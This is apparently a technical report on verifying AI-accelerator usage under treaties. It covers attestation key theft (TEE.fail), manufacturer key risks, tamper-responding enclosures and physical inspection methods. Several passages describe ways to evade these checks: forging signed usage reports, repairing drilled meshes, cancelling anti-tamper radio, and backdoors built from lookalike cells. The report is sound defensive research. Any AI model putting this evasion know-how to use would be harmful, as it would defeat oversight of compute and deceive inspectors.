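In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed how cheaply an attacker can obtain attestation keys from some server processors. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect a customer's code and data even from the owner of the machine. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. They built it from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000.

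The processors' memory encryption always produces the same encrypted pattern for the same data at the same address, so repeated patterns reveal something about the data. The researchers used this weakness to recover an Intel key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. Intel's checks had rated the machine they attacked as fully up to date. With the key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports about software that had no protection. The earlier glitching attack on AMD's secure processor also yielded attestation keys, but it required inducing a fault.

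They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The forged Intel report made the GPU appear to belong to their machine, which is the third forgery in the table above. The researchers did not extract a GPU key or inject any faults.

The recording device would not work in the same way on an H100, because its memory, though unencrypted, is inside the package.

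TEE.fail is more directly relevant to schemes in which a processor attests on an accelerator's behalf. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the Nvidia report inside the Intel report, so that one signature covers both. This prevents an owner from mixing reports from different machines, unless the owner can forge the Intel signature. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests permanently pairing AI chips that lack attestation hardware with host processors that have it. A usage count signed by the host processor would be only as trustworthy as that processor's key.

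Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same view of the attack on AMD processors and says the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel cannot fix the encryption in current processors with an update.

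This position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where customers rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the machines, but not for treaty verification, where the operator is the suspected attacker. Some blockchain networks had mistakenly relied on operators in the same way, accepting any machine with a valid attestation. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer in that field, every network that published a response either already had further admission controls or added them.

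### Keys held by the manufacturer

An attacker who steals a key from the manufacturer does not have to open a chip. How much the attacker can forge depends on the key's place in the certificate chain. In the H100's chain, as Gu and colleagues reconstructed it, a provisioning authority at Nvidia signs each GPU's identity certificate. Above that authority are a certificate for the GPU model and Nvidia's root certificate.

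| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Reports from that chip with one set of firmware | New firmware, which gives the chip a new key, and withdrawal of the old certificate |
| One chip's identity key | Reports from that chip with any firmware | Removing the chip from the register or identifying it in another way |
| The provisioning key | Identities for any number of invented chips | New certificates for every genuine chip that depends on the key |
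| The root key | Complete certificate chains | A new root in every inspector's software, and new certificates below it |

Revoking a provisioning certificate would make every untampered chip certified under it fail inspection too. The treaty body would have to choose between accepting possible forgeries and suspending checks on perhaps thousands of accelerators until they had new certificates.

A government might get attestation keys from the manufacturer instead of stealing them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that a TEE manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. The essay on permissionless TEEs argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for every processor they ship, and that the US government could secretly compel them to hand over keys, though its author calls this speculative. Nvidia says it destroys its copies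 of each chip's private identity key, but it still needs a provisioning key to certify new chips.

The manufacturer can also sign firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists abuse of this authority among the problems of relying on an untrusted chip designer. If official firmware under-reported hours, genuine chips would sign false counts, and the firmware's measurement would be on the approved list unless inspectors had examined the code themselves.

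Either side of an agreement could use these powers. The manufacturer's government could make its own accelerators appear idle. With a copy of a rival's chip key, it could also sign a false report of 1,264 hours of use and accuse the rival of cheating.

### Limiting the damage

A separate key for each chip is the most basic protection. Chuang and colleagues showed the danger of a shared key when they attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key. They extracted a private key from one machine, which let them obtain the master key and gave them the ability to break the confidentiality of the whole network. If 10,000 accelerators have unrelated keys, a laboratory has to repeat the extraction 10,000 times to get them all.

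Generating each key on its own chip removes the risk that a copy survives at the factory. It doesn't stop a laboratory from reading the key later, or someone with the provisioning key from certifying keys for chips that don't exist. Inspectors can guard against these fake chips by reading the public key directly from each accelerator they physically inspect, instead of copying the manufacturer's list.

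A report should also be valid for only one device and one inspection. The chip could add a value S that identifies the inspector's encrypted session:

σ = Sign(sk, [ID, N, C, M, S])

An attestation report bound to one session would fail in another. *PRA-TLS* (2026) adds a check that two protected programs are on the same machine. Each program derives a secret key specific to its machine. One encrypts the verifier's random number, and the other can decrypt it only if it has derived the same key. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) instead ties a processor's report to evidence from a separate security module in the same chassis. Both designs are for server processors, and a version for accelerators would need a comparable link between the GPU and its board. Neither would help much against an attacker who had extracted the secrets the link depends on.

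Using several independent certifiers would reduce reliance on the manufacturer's keys. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a machine issues a second certificate for the machine's chip identity. The verifier accepts a report only if the identities in both certificates match. This check added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel processors. A stolen attestation key remains tied to the chip it came from, so an attacker cannot use it to pass off another machine as one of the organisation's.

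The design would need two changes for use in a treaty. It assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, but an inspected state has physical access to its own accelerators. The second certificate covers only the chip's identity, because attestation keys change with every security update. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could therefore certify a new key under an existing identity, and the two certificates would still match. A treaty body could prevent this on chips like the H100 by also certifying the permanent public identity key.

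Independent certifiers can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, which Sakurai considers faster. Inspectors at isolated sites would need to bring a recent list of withdrawn certificates. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* identifies Intel's planned ownership certificates as another option. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity, so certificates for the old one no longer apply. On a metered accelerator, an inspector would need to be present for such a reset, because the owner could otherwise use it to escape an unfavorable usage count.

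### Records already in doubt

Revoking a stolen key prevents inspectors from accepting new reports signed with it, but cannot show which of the old ones were genuine. Suppose inspectors learn in June that a laboratory has a chip's key, and they last examined the chip in January. Any report since January could be forged, and a forged signature looks the same as a real one. The date inside a report doesn't help, because a forger can write any date. Inspectors can rely only on their own records of when each report arrived. If the key leaked at the factory, even reports from before January are suspect.

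If the chip survives and its meter is intact, inspectors can register a new key and read the count again. The total would reveal sixty hidden hours, but not when they occurred. If the laboratory destroyed the chip, inspectors cannot read the count.

Depositing records early would limit the damage from a stolen key. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that an AI chip sign its log entries, send them to a server the inspectors trust, and wait for an acknowledgement before it continues working. A thief who obtains the key later cannot alter entries already on the server. But a chip being shipped in a crate has no connection, so the server would hold one entry from before departure and another from after arrival, but none from the journey.

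A leaked key also gives a dishonest owner a defence. If inspectors use a signed report of 1,264 hours to accuse him, he can claim that the manufacturer or a rival state forged it. The inspectors would then need evidence that does not depend on the key, such as electricity records from the undeclared site or the count in the chip itself.

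## Packages that detect and respond to intrusion

A stolen attestation key is dangerous mainly because nobody knows the attacker has it. A tamper-responding package is meant to reveal the break-in and prevent the theft, using sensors to detect the intrusion so that the chip can erase the key before the attacker reaches it. Companies already keep payment and cloud-service keys in such packages, called hardware security modules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes similar enclosures for AI accelerators, with a small processor inside to check how each accelerator is used.

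### What the inspector sees when the key is gone

Suppose an attacker diverts the crate and drills into an accelerator's enclosure to reach the usage meter. The sensors raise an alarm and the chip erases its attestation key. The attacker can still run the accelerator for sixty hours, and may even set the count back to 1,204. But when the inspector at the second site sends her random number, the chip cannot sign a reply, so it fails a check it would have passed without the sensors. The inspector does not learn what happened to the chip, but she knows to set it aside, and the owner has to explain the failure.

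The owner could also run the accelerator without opening the enclosure, since that only requires connecting power and data. The meter would then count the hours as usual.

All this assumes that the chip can permanently erase its key. The H100 cannot easily do so, because it would derive the attestation key again from its fuses at the next full reset. A chip designed for an enclosure would have to store the key, or a value that unlocks it, in a form it can destroy. Most security modules use battery-backed memory for this. Alternatively, the enclosure itself can supply the value.

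### Conductive meshes

The usual sensor is a mesh of fine wires around the protected circuit board. A monitoring circuit checks the wires continuously and raises an alarm if a drill cuts one. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) compares the meshes in two commercial modules. IBM's 4765 has four layers of winding tracks with no visible gaps, set in opaque resin, and the layout varies from one module to the next. HP's Atalla module has a single loop, with tracks and gaps a millimetre wide.

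The width of a mesh's tracks and gaps determines the smallest hole it is certain to detect. If the tracks and gaps are each 100 micrometres wide, a 300-micrometre hole always cuts through at least one track. A mesh with millimetre-wide tracks and gaps is certain to detect only holes about 3 millimetres across or larger.

If a mesh's monitor measures only electrical resistance, an attacker may be able to evade it by measuring a track's resistance and connecting a matching resistor in its place. Capacitance, the amount of charge that two conductors hold at a given voltage, is harder to imitate because the capacitances in a fine mesh are so small that an added wire can change the reading.

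### A cover that supplies the key

Immler and colleagues used this sensitivity to build a cover that needs no battery. The cover is a flexible circuit 14 centimetres square, made with ordinary commercial technology. Sixteen electrodes in one layer cross sixteen in another to form 256 tiny capacitors. Their capacitances vary randomly from one cover to the next, so the cover acts as a PUF. Each time the system starts, a circuit under the cover measures the differences in capacitance between pairs of capacitors, which cancels most of the variation common to the whole sheet. It then turns the 128 results into a key that decrypts the system's secrets.

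A hole in the mesh changes the values, so the circuit computes a different key and the secrets stay encrypted even if nothing detects the attack as it happens. While the system is running, the mesh also works as an ordinary alarm.

The team made 115 covers and drilled into several of them. They had to switch off the check for broken wires to see how the key alone would respond. For the more advanced tests, they also reconnected the severed electrodes, as a skilled attacker would.

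| Test | Values that no longer matched, out of 128 | Unpredictability lost from the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | 47 | At least 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, electrodes reconnected with fine wire | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, electrodes reconnected | 8 | About 28 bits |

An attacker who has lost 80 bits of the key must search about 10²⁴ combinations, which is impractical. Losing 28 bits leaves only a few hundred million, which a computer can search easily if the attacker knows the remaining values. Immler and colleagues point out that the attacker would still have to extract those values through the hole, and they know of no way to do that through such a small hole. Their 5-millimetre attack was also easier than it would be in practice, because they had already opened the chip's packaging, left out the heatsink and repaired the inner electrodes before fitting the cover.

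A more basic problem is that a change in temperature could alter some values as much as drilling does. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, analysed measurements from the same covers at temperatures from −20 to 60 °C. Most values shifted by up to 700 units from their level at 20 °C, and the largest shift at 60 °C was 1,500. Immler and colleagues count a shift of 500 as enough to destroy a value.

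The key generator has to correct such errors, or honest owners will lose their keys in hot weather. But error correction can also remove the errors caused by drilling, and an attacker can get away with an imperfect repair if the remaining errors are small enough to be corrected. Garb and colleagues designed a code intended to correct errors from temperature changes but not those from drilling. In simulation, a secret with 306 bits of unpredictability kept 100 bits of security against an attacker who drills. The code still needs testing on real covers that have been both drilled and roughly handled in transport.

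Immler and others had earlier made a version that wraps around a whole circuit board. Garb and colleagues give its size as 18.5 by 9 centimetres, large enough to enclose a small security module but not a server full of accelerators.

### Radio inside the box

Radio waves can monitor a larger space without a mesh on every wall. One antenna inside a metal case transmits, and another receives the signal after it bounces around the interior. Any object that enters the case changes the paths the waves take. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Tamper Radio* by using a robot to push metal needles through holes in the lid.

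Their system compares each new measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. At each of 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, it calculates:

d = 1 − 2ab ÷ (a² + b²)

Here a is the strength of the received signal in the reference and b is its strength now. The value of d is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the signal has halved. The system averages d over the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

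In an empty metal box, the radio reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was at least 16 millimetres inside. Detection was much harder in a working server, because its fans move and its temperature changes with workload. The researchers first identified the least stable frequencies and discarded 30% of them. Over ten days, they repeatedly inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. The system detected insertions at 114 to 116 of 117 points with a laboratory instrument and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost under $5 each.

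These results cover only the part of the server that the antennas reached well. The lid had 170 usable holes, and the researchers excluded most of the others because radio coverage there was poor. Waves are also weak close to the metal walls, so the underside of a circuit board mounted near the bottom could be exposed to attack. More antennas would help but would add complexity. Staat and colleagues suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect than the metal needles they tried.

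The radio also takes time to react. Each measurement averages ten sweeps of about a quarter of a second each with the laboratory instrument, so it takes about 2.5 seconds. A mesh with a simple continuity check can respond much sooner, though faster radio equipment would narrow the gap.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) later examined noise and deliberate deception. They put antennas in a desktop computer and tested 250 needle positions. With 7 gigahertz of bandwidth they detected every insertion, but such a wide band overlaps frequencies that regulators have assigned to other users. With only 20 megahertz, they missed 77% of insertions at one frequency setting.

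A single fan made the narrow-band system unreliable. With the alarm threshold set while the fan was off, about 83% of untampered readings raised an alarm once the fan was running. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of the needles. The researchers then added a panel of 64 reflectors that can change how radio waves bounce inside the case. After they tuned the panel to reduce the fan's influence, the system missed about 23% of the needles with no false alarms.

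The panel could also help detect an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel the effect of his needle. To compute that signal, he has to learn how the waves travel inside the case, perhaps by building a replica. Switching the panel between secret settings changes how the waves travel, so the signal he computed no longer cancels the needle's effect. In the researchers' tests, which added the cancelling signal mathematically instead of transmitting it, the system missed fewer than 10% of attacks at the best frequencies.

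The two approaches can be combined. *Enclosure-PUF*, a 2018 conference talk by Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte, described using radio measurements of an enclosure to protect secrets without a circuit that detects attacks or deletes data. But Staat and colleagues caution that it is not easy to establish how much unpredictability a radio measurement contains, and therefore how strong a key it could supply.

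### What to do after an alarm

Erasing the key protects the signed record but leaves a working accelerator. Whether the enclosure should also disable the chip depends on the agreement. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, provided that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. They argue that a break-in must permanently disable the chip if the agreement relies on it to block forbidden work in future.

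| Response | What it protects | What it may leave behind | Status for accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys | The signature and encrypted secrets | A usable accelerator | Common in security modules, but still proposed for accelerator enclosures |
| Burn antifuses that the chip needs left intact | Against further use of the accelerator | Secrets in other memory | Proposal that requires a new chip design |
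| Discharge capacitors into the chip | Against further use of the accelerator | Secrets in surviving memory | Proposal that might suit existing designs |
| Ignite a reactive material on the die | Against further use, and possibly against reading the die | Fragments that a laboratory could study | Experimental proposal |

The capacitors would store energy during normal operation and release it as a surge too strong for the chip's circuits. The reactive material would be nanothermite, a fine powder mixture that burns very hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

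A destroyed accelerator may still contain a readable key, because a voltage surge could ruin the processor without changing the fuses that hold the key. An enclosure that disables its accelerator should therefore erase the keys first. A PUF enclosure protects the keys, but it disables the accelerator only if the accelerator needs something encrypted with the lost key. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the firmware, but they note that an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy could use it on every chip.

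For a chip in transit, erasing the key seems better than destroying the accelerator. The inspector needs to know that someone interfered, and she can tell from the missing signature. Destroying the accelerator would also deny it to the attacker, but the owner would lose a chip with each false alarm.

### A chip without power

Most security enclosures need a battery when external power is disconnected. Their makers switch on the alarm at the factory, and it must stay on through shipping and storage. Immler and colleagues report that rough handling and extreme temperatures make false alarms more likely during shipping. Suppliers therefore typically ship these modules by priority service, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified its 4765 module for operation only between 10 and 35 °C.

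Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, identify a further conflict between saving a monitor's battery and taking sensitive measurements, which use more energy. On a thirty-day sea voyage, a monitor that draws a thousandth of a watt would use 0.72 watt-hours, about as much as a coin cell holds. One that draws a whole watt would use 720 watt-hours, more than ten laptop batteries hold. Measuring less often would save power, but the gaps would give an attacker time to work.

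Anti-tamper radio has the same problem. Staat and colleagues' design needs continuous battery power, and it must treat any power interruption as a possible attack, since someone could have altered the monitor while it was off. Their tests included temperature swings from computing, but not the cold, humidity, vibration and shocks of transport. Monitoring a powered-off chip is easier in one respect, because its fans are still. The system could use a separate reference measurement for the powered-off state, taken just before departure.

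A PUF enclosure can travel without a battery, but it checks for tampering only when it is next switched on. An attacker who has the crate for two weeks can therefore drill, work inside and attempt a repair without raising any alarm. The attack fails only if the enclosure has changed too much to pass the check. A battery-backed mesh could erase the key within moments of the first cut, regardless of any later repair.

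A laboratory might capture the enclosure's value while the chip is running, as it might with a PUF on the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that an attacker would have to destroy the PUF before reaching the wires and registers that carry the value. This arrangement would be difficult to achieve if the attacker could see through the cover with infrared light, so the materials need testing against optical methods as well as drills.

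Using both methods would cover more cases, because the battery-backed alarm would respond during the journey and the PUF would check the enclosure on arrival, even if the battery had gone flat. If the alarm erased its key but the PUF still matched, inspectors would have some evidence of an innocent power failure. But if inspectors accepted a flat battery as an excuse, an attacker would drain it first. The arrival report should therefore show which check failed.

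### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 10,000 accelerators travel to a new site, and each enclosure has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm during the journey:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 chips disabled

That is the average, and the number would sometimes be higher by chance. If false alarms occur independently, more than 20 would occur in about one in 600 journeys without tampering. The two sides could agree to investigate further whenever the number exceeded 20. An attacker might then hide about ten extra failures among the expected ones, but ten chips would be of little use for training a large model.

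False alarms in transit are unlikely to be independent, though. If the heating fails in an aircraft hold, every enclosure in it gets cold at once, and hundreds may erase their keys. A temperature recorder supplied by the inspectors could help them judge whether the cold explained the alarms, but it would not prove that nobody opened an enclosure during the flight.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 0.1% of journeys, testers would need about 3,000 journeys without one. No prototype described here has had a similar test. Staat and colleagues monitored one server for ten days. Both radio studies reported zero false alarms because the researchers set the threshold just above the untampered measurements they already had.

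The harm from a false alarm depends on how the enclosure responds. If it only erases its key, the accelerator is undamaged and could return to service with a new key after inspectors examine it. The old count is no longer reliable, because an attacker may have changed it before causing the alarm. The new key should therefore start a new record, and the treaty body would have to decide how to treat the period without a reliable count. If the enclosure destroys the chip, the owner also loses the hardware, and inspectors can no longer test whether the meter works.

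### Getting the heat out

A security module can sit in a sealed box because it produces little heat. Nvidia's B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, and nearly all of that heat has to pass through any enclosure around the chip.

A rough calculation shows why the flexible cover would not work between the chip and its cooler. The temperature difference across a layer is:

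temperature difference = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

The insulating layers in Immler and colleagues' cover total 129 micrometres. If they conduct heat like a typical plastic, at 0.2 watts per metre per degree, and the silicon has an area of 16 square centimetres, about twice that of an H100 die, then conducting 1,200 watts through them would require a temperature difference of roughly 480 °C. Spreading the heat evenly over the whole 14-centimetre cover would reduce this to about 40 °C, but even that would add to the heat the cooler already has to handle and disturb the mesh's measurements.

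Petrie and Aarne describe ways to let heat through an enclosure without leaving a straight path for tools. Air could pass through a metal-coated foam, with radio sensors monitoring the foam's exact shape. Liquid coolant could flow through a similar barrier, or it could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and give up its heat at the boundary. The closed loop avoids an open path for the coolant, but a leak or failed pump inside a sealed enclosure would be difficult to repair. The fan experiment suggests that radio sensors would also have to allow for the movement of air and liquid.

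An accelerator is unpowered during transport, so there is almost no heat to remove. Inspectors could put it in a temporary sealed box with its own mesh and battery, then open the box together with the owner at the destination. This would avoid most of the cooling problem and would not require redesigning the accelerator. The box would protect the chip only between the two sites, so it would not stop an attacker who altered the chip before packing. Inspectors would also need evidence on arrival that no one had broken into the box, such as a fresh signature from a key that the box erases when someone breaks in.

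### Where to put the boundary

An enclosure around the die alone leaves an attacker the least room to work. According to Petrie and Aarne, tampering with the logic inside would probably require an instrument such as a focused ion beam, and the manufacturer could add the enclosure early in the supply chain. But the power supply would remain outside, so an attacker could still try voltage glitches. If the usage count were stored in a separate flash chip, that chip and its connection to the die would also be outside.

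An enclosure around the whole board can include the voltage regulators and the flash chip. The attacker can then disturb only the power that enters the board, and the regulators and capacitors inside smooth out much of the disturbance. But a larger enclosure has more connections and more surface to protect. Immler and colleagues build a vertical barrier into their board to stop an attacker from entering at the sides, between the top and bottom covers.

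Enclosing a whole tray or rack could be quicker to deploy than building protection into each accelerator, because the enclosure can follow the standard dimensions of trays and racks instead of the details of each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development. However, a single successful break-in to a shared enclosure would give the attacker access to every accelerator inside.

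Repairs become the main problem as the enclosure grows. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed tray of eight has about a 34% chance of at least one failure, and a sealed rack of 72 has about a 98% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the rack can keep working without being opened. Spares are easier to use in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where the accelerators communicate through central switches, than in a grid like the one that connects Google's AI chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

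Anti-tamper radio makes repairs easier than a mesh glued in place does, because a technician can open the case, replace a part and record a new reference. Inspectors would have to control the recording. Otherwise, an owner could install a hidden device and then record a new reference, making the device part of the approved interior.

If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per enclosure regardless of size, larger enclosures do not change the average number of accelerators lost to false alarms. For 10,000 accelerators in racks of 72, the average is still about ten, but the losses come in groups of 72. Most journeys would have no losses, and about one in eight would lose at least one whole rack. The rate might also rise with size, since a rack has more cables and panels that can shift in transit.

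If an agreement involves regular shipments, the protective boundary has to travel with the accelerator. An enclosure around a rack no longer protects the accelerators once an operator removes them and ships them separately. A protected board or a sealed shipping box therefore fits the scenario in which a count must match at two sites better than a protected room does.

### Certified modules and what their record shows

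FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, requires a strong enclosure at Level 3. If the enclosure has a door or removable cover, opening it must cause the module to erase its unprotected keys, and the design must prevent probing through ventilation holes. At Level 4, the module must detect penetration of the enclosure from any direction and respond by erasing those keys. A Level 4 module must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages and against fault injection. At Level 3, the manufacturer can instead show by testing that extreme temperatures and voltages do not compromise security.

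The level does not directly measure how much an attack would cost. HP's module was certified at both Level 3 and Level 4 under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. Both versions of the module used the coarse millimetre mesh, and the only apparent difference Immler and colleagues found was that the Level 4 version erased its keys if the temperature left a certain range. A treaty body could use the standard as a starting point, but it would need its own tests for attacks by laboratories with a state's resources.

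In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified at Level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They write that nobody has publicly broken these devices, though an older IBM coprocessor was broken. In 2021, Staat and colleagues knew of no public, successful attack in the field on a state-of-the-art security module. They cite research on simpler devices, in which needles defeated the tamper protection of two payment terminals and exposed card details and PINs.

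A clean public record is only moderate evidence that these enclosures are strong. Manufacturers keep most design details secret, which makes independent research slow and expensive, and a state that had defeated an enclosure would have strong reason to keep that secret. The record also concerns small modules that stay cool. Enclosing a 1,200-watt accelerator could introduce openings and temperature changes that the certified designs never had to handle.

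Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states can probably do it. They do not know how much an attack would cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against attackers with a state's resources as an open challenge. The published prototypes described here protect circuit boards, a server and a desktop computer. Petrie and Aarne still listed a tamper-evident accelerator enclosure as future work.

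A covert attacker also has to restore the enclosure so that it passes inspection on arrival. Practising on spare enclosures helps him less if each has its own PUF or randomised mesh, because what he learns from one does not fully apply to the next. But if he finds a flaw in the alarm circuit that every enclosure shares, he may not have to cut the mesh.

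## Physical traces that inspectors could find

If an accelerator has no protective enclosure, an attacker has no alarm to defeat but may still leave marks on the die, the package or the circuit board. Inspectors could look for solder that the factory did not apply, a refitted cooler, or a hole in the silicon. The traces they find depend largely on how much of the accelerator the attacker had to take apart.

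### Marks left by each attack

The last column of the table shows whether each result has been demonstrated or only inferred from how the attack works. The demonstrations all used chips other than data-centre accelerators.

| Attack | Likely marks | Ways to find them | Harm to the chip | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitching | Board: solder residue, scratched coating, missing or replaced capacitors. Package and die: usually none | Magnified photographs, X-ray images of solder joints, impedance measurement | None | Tests detected attached wires and missing components; detection after a careful repair is an inference |
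| Laser injection | Package: disturbed cooler and thermal material. Die: none, unless the attacker thinned it. Board: usually none | Photographs of the thermal material, acoustic measurement of the die's thickness | None, but the cooler has to come off | Tests detected a missing cooler and a slightly polished package; detection of a refitted cooler is an inference |
| Decapsulation with probing | Die: holes and added metal contacts. Package: missing material. Board: new solder joints if the package came off | Optical and infrared microscopy, X-ray images | None, but the cooler has to come off | Inference |
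| Circuit editing | Die: a hole in the back, cut or added wires. Package: disturbed thermal material. Board: usually none | Infrared microscopy for the hole, electron microscopy for the wiring | Electron microscopy destroys the chip | Tests found most mismatches between chips and altered design files; detection of an edit to a finished chip is an inference |
| Chip substitution | Die: different timing and other individual properties. Package: different surface texture. Board: new solder joints if only the chip changed | Timing tests, surface photographs, X-ray images | None | Timing tests can identify individual GPUs; detection of a state's substitute is an inference |

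Some attacks may leave no lasting mark. A voltage glitch is momentary, and an attacker who uses spring-loaded contacts instead of solder may leave only faint scratches on the board. *BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik, 2024) notes that many attacks through the back of a die now require only removing the heatsink, so the only evidence may be in the thermal material under it. If the attacker got a copy of the attestation key from the manufacturer, the chip will have no marks because nobody tampered with it.

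### Looking without destroying the chip

An ordinary optical microscope can show details down to about half a micrometre, which is enough for solder residue and tool marks. Infrared microscopy also shows what lies beneath the back surface of the die. Its resolution is about 0.8 micrometres with 1.1-micrometre light and a good lens in air, according to the formula in the section on circuit editing, which is far too coarse to show a single cut wire in an H100. But an attacker working from the back has to dig through the silicon to reach the wire, and the hole would probably be several micrometres wide. The attacker could fill the hole, but would have difficulty making the filling look like the original crystal.

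Acoustic microscopes send ultrasound into the package and record the echoes. Sound travels through silicon at about 8,400 metres per second, so the echo from the far side of the die shows how thick the die is:

thickness = speed × echo time ÷ 2

An ultrasound echo takes about 185 nanoseconds to return through a die 775 micrometres thick, but only about 24 if an attacker has thinned the die to 100 micrometres. Removing even 10 micrometres would shorten the time by more than 2 nanoseconds, which an inspector might notice if she had an earlier measurement of the same chip. Ultrasound also reflects strongly from air gaps, so it can reveal layers that have separated. The method usually needs water between the instrument and the sample, so inspectors would have to wet the accelerator and dry it afterwards.

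Laboratory X-ray machines can show solder joints and larger connections inside the package without removing anything. A processor that someone has detached and resoldered may have joints of a different shape. Seeing the wiring on the die is much harder. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), non-destructive X-ray and infrared methods either have limited resolution or need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays.

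Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used a synchrotron to image chip wiring in three dimensions, at a resolution of about 19 nanometres in 2019 and about 4 nanometres in 2024. But they imaged tiny regions, and first had to thin the chip or cut out a sample. If each image covered a square 40 micrometres wide, an H100 die would need about 500,000 of them. The method could help inspectors examine a suspicious spot on a chip they are willing to lose, but it could not screen a consignment.

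### Taking sample chips apart

If the agreement lets inspectors destroy a few accelerators, they can expose the circuits layer by layer and photograph them with an electron microscope. In the best public test of this method, from 2023, researchers compared several thousand images of four chips with the chips' design files and found 37 of 40 differences, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. They found every difference on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips but missed three on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip's logic.

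The researchers changed the design files after manufacture and left the chips unaltered, so the chips no longer matched their files. This fairly tested whether software could spot a wrong cell, but it provides little evidence about finding the holes and metal deposits left by a focused ion beam. The images also showed the lowest layers of the chip, so they could miss a wire cut in a layer above.

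False alarms would be a problem on a larger chip. The software wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. At that rate, an accelerator with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. If inspectors examined only the root of trust and usage meter, and these had a million cells between them, there would be about 330 false alarms to check by hand, which is feasible.

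Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the images with a method based on the positions of the vertical connections in each cell. It missed none of the altered cells and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But they also found pairs of different cells that look identical or nearly identical from the back. The cells in most of these pairs do opposite things, such as one always outputting 0 and the other always outputting 1. If the circuit that enables a usage meter depended on such a cell, swapping it for the other one in the pair could leave the meter permanently off.

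To show that the problem was serious, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor that used only swaps of this type and would be invisible in images like those from 2023. The 28-nanometre cell library had considerably more lookalike pairs than the older ones, which is a bad sign for accelerators, although other manufacturers' libraries may differ. Designers can avoid these pairs in security circuits with little overhead.

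These swaps happen during or before manufacturing, since nobody can replace a cell in a finished chip. They are a concern if a state controls the factory that makes its accelerators, or can tamper with the design files. Microscopes that show the silicon's chemical treatment can distinguish some of the lookalikes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect this to be costly and difficult across a whole die. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of a chip's contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

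### Measuring electrical impedance

Impedance measurement is cheaper and leaves the chip intact. Every chip receives power through a network of voltage regulators, capacitors, board layers, package connections and wires on the die. The network's impedance is its opposition to a changing current. If a current varying by one ampere at a given frequency makes the voltage vary by half a millivolt, the impedance at that frequency is half a milliohm.

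Repeating the measurement at many frequencies gives a profile of the whole network, because the regulator dominates at low frequencies, the package in the middle and the die at high ones. The profile has a prominent peak where the inductance of the package (L) resonates with the capacitance of the die (C):

frequency = 1 ÷ (2π√(LC))

With an inductance of 10 picohenries and a capacitance of one microfarad, the peak is at about 50 megahertz. A 1% increase in capacitance lowers that frequency by a quarter of a megahertz.

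In *ImpedanceVerif*, Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023) measured impedance profiles using circuits on the chip itself. They used commercial FPGA boards, loading one circuit to draw a varying current and another to sense the voltage. They then tampered with the boards and packages as an attacker would. The impedance profile changed measurably when they added or removed components, attached a wire, slightly polished the package, or held an electromagnetic probe near it. These tests are especially useful because the researchers altered real hardware instead of comparing genuine chips with counterfeits.

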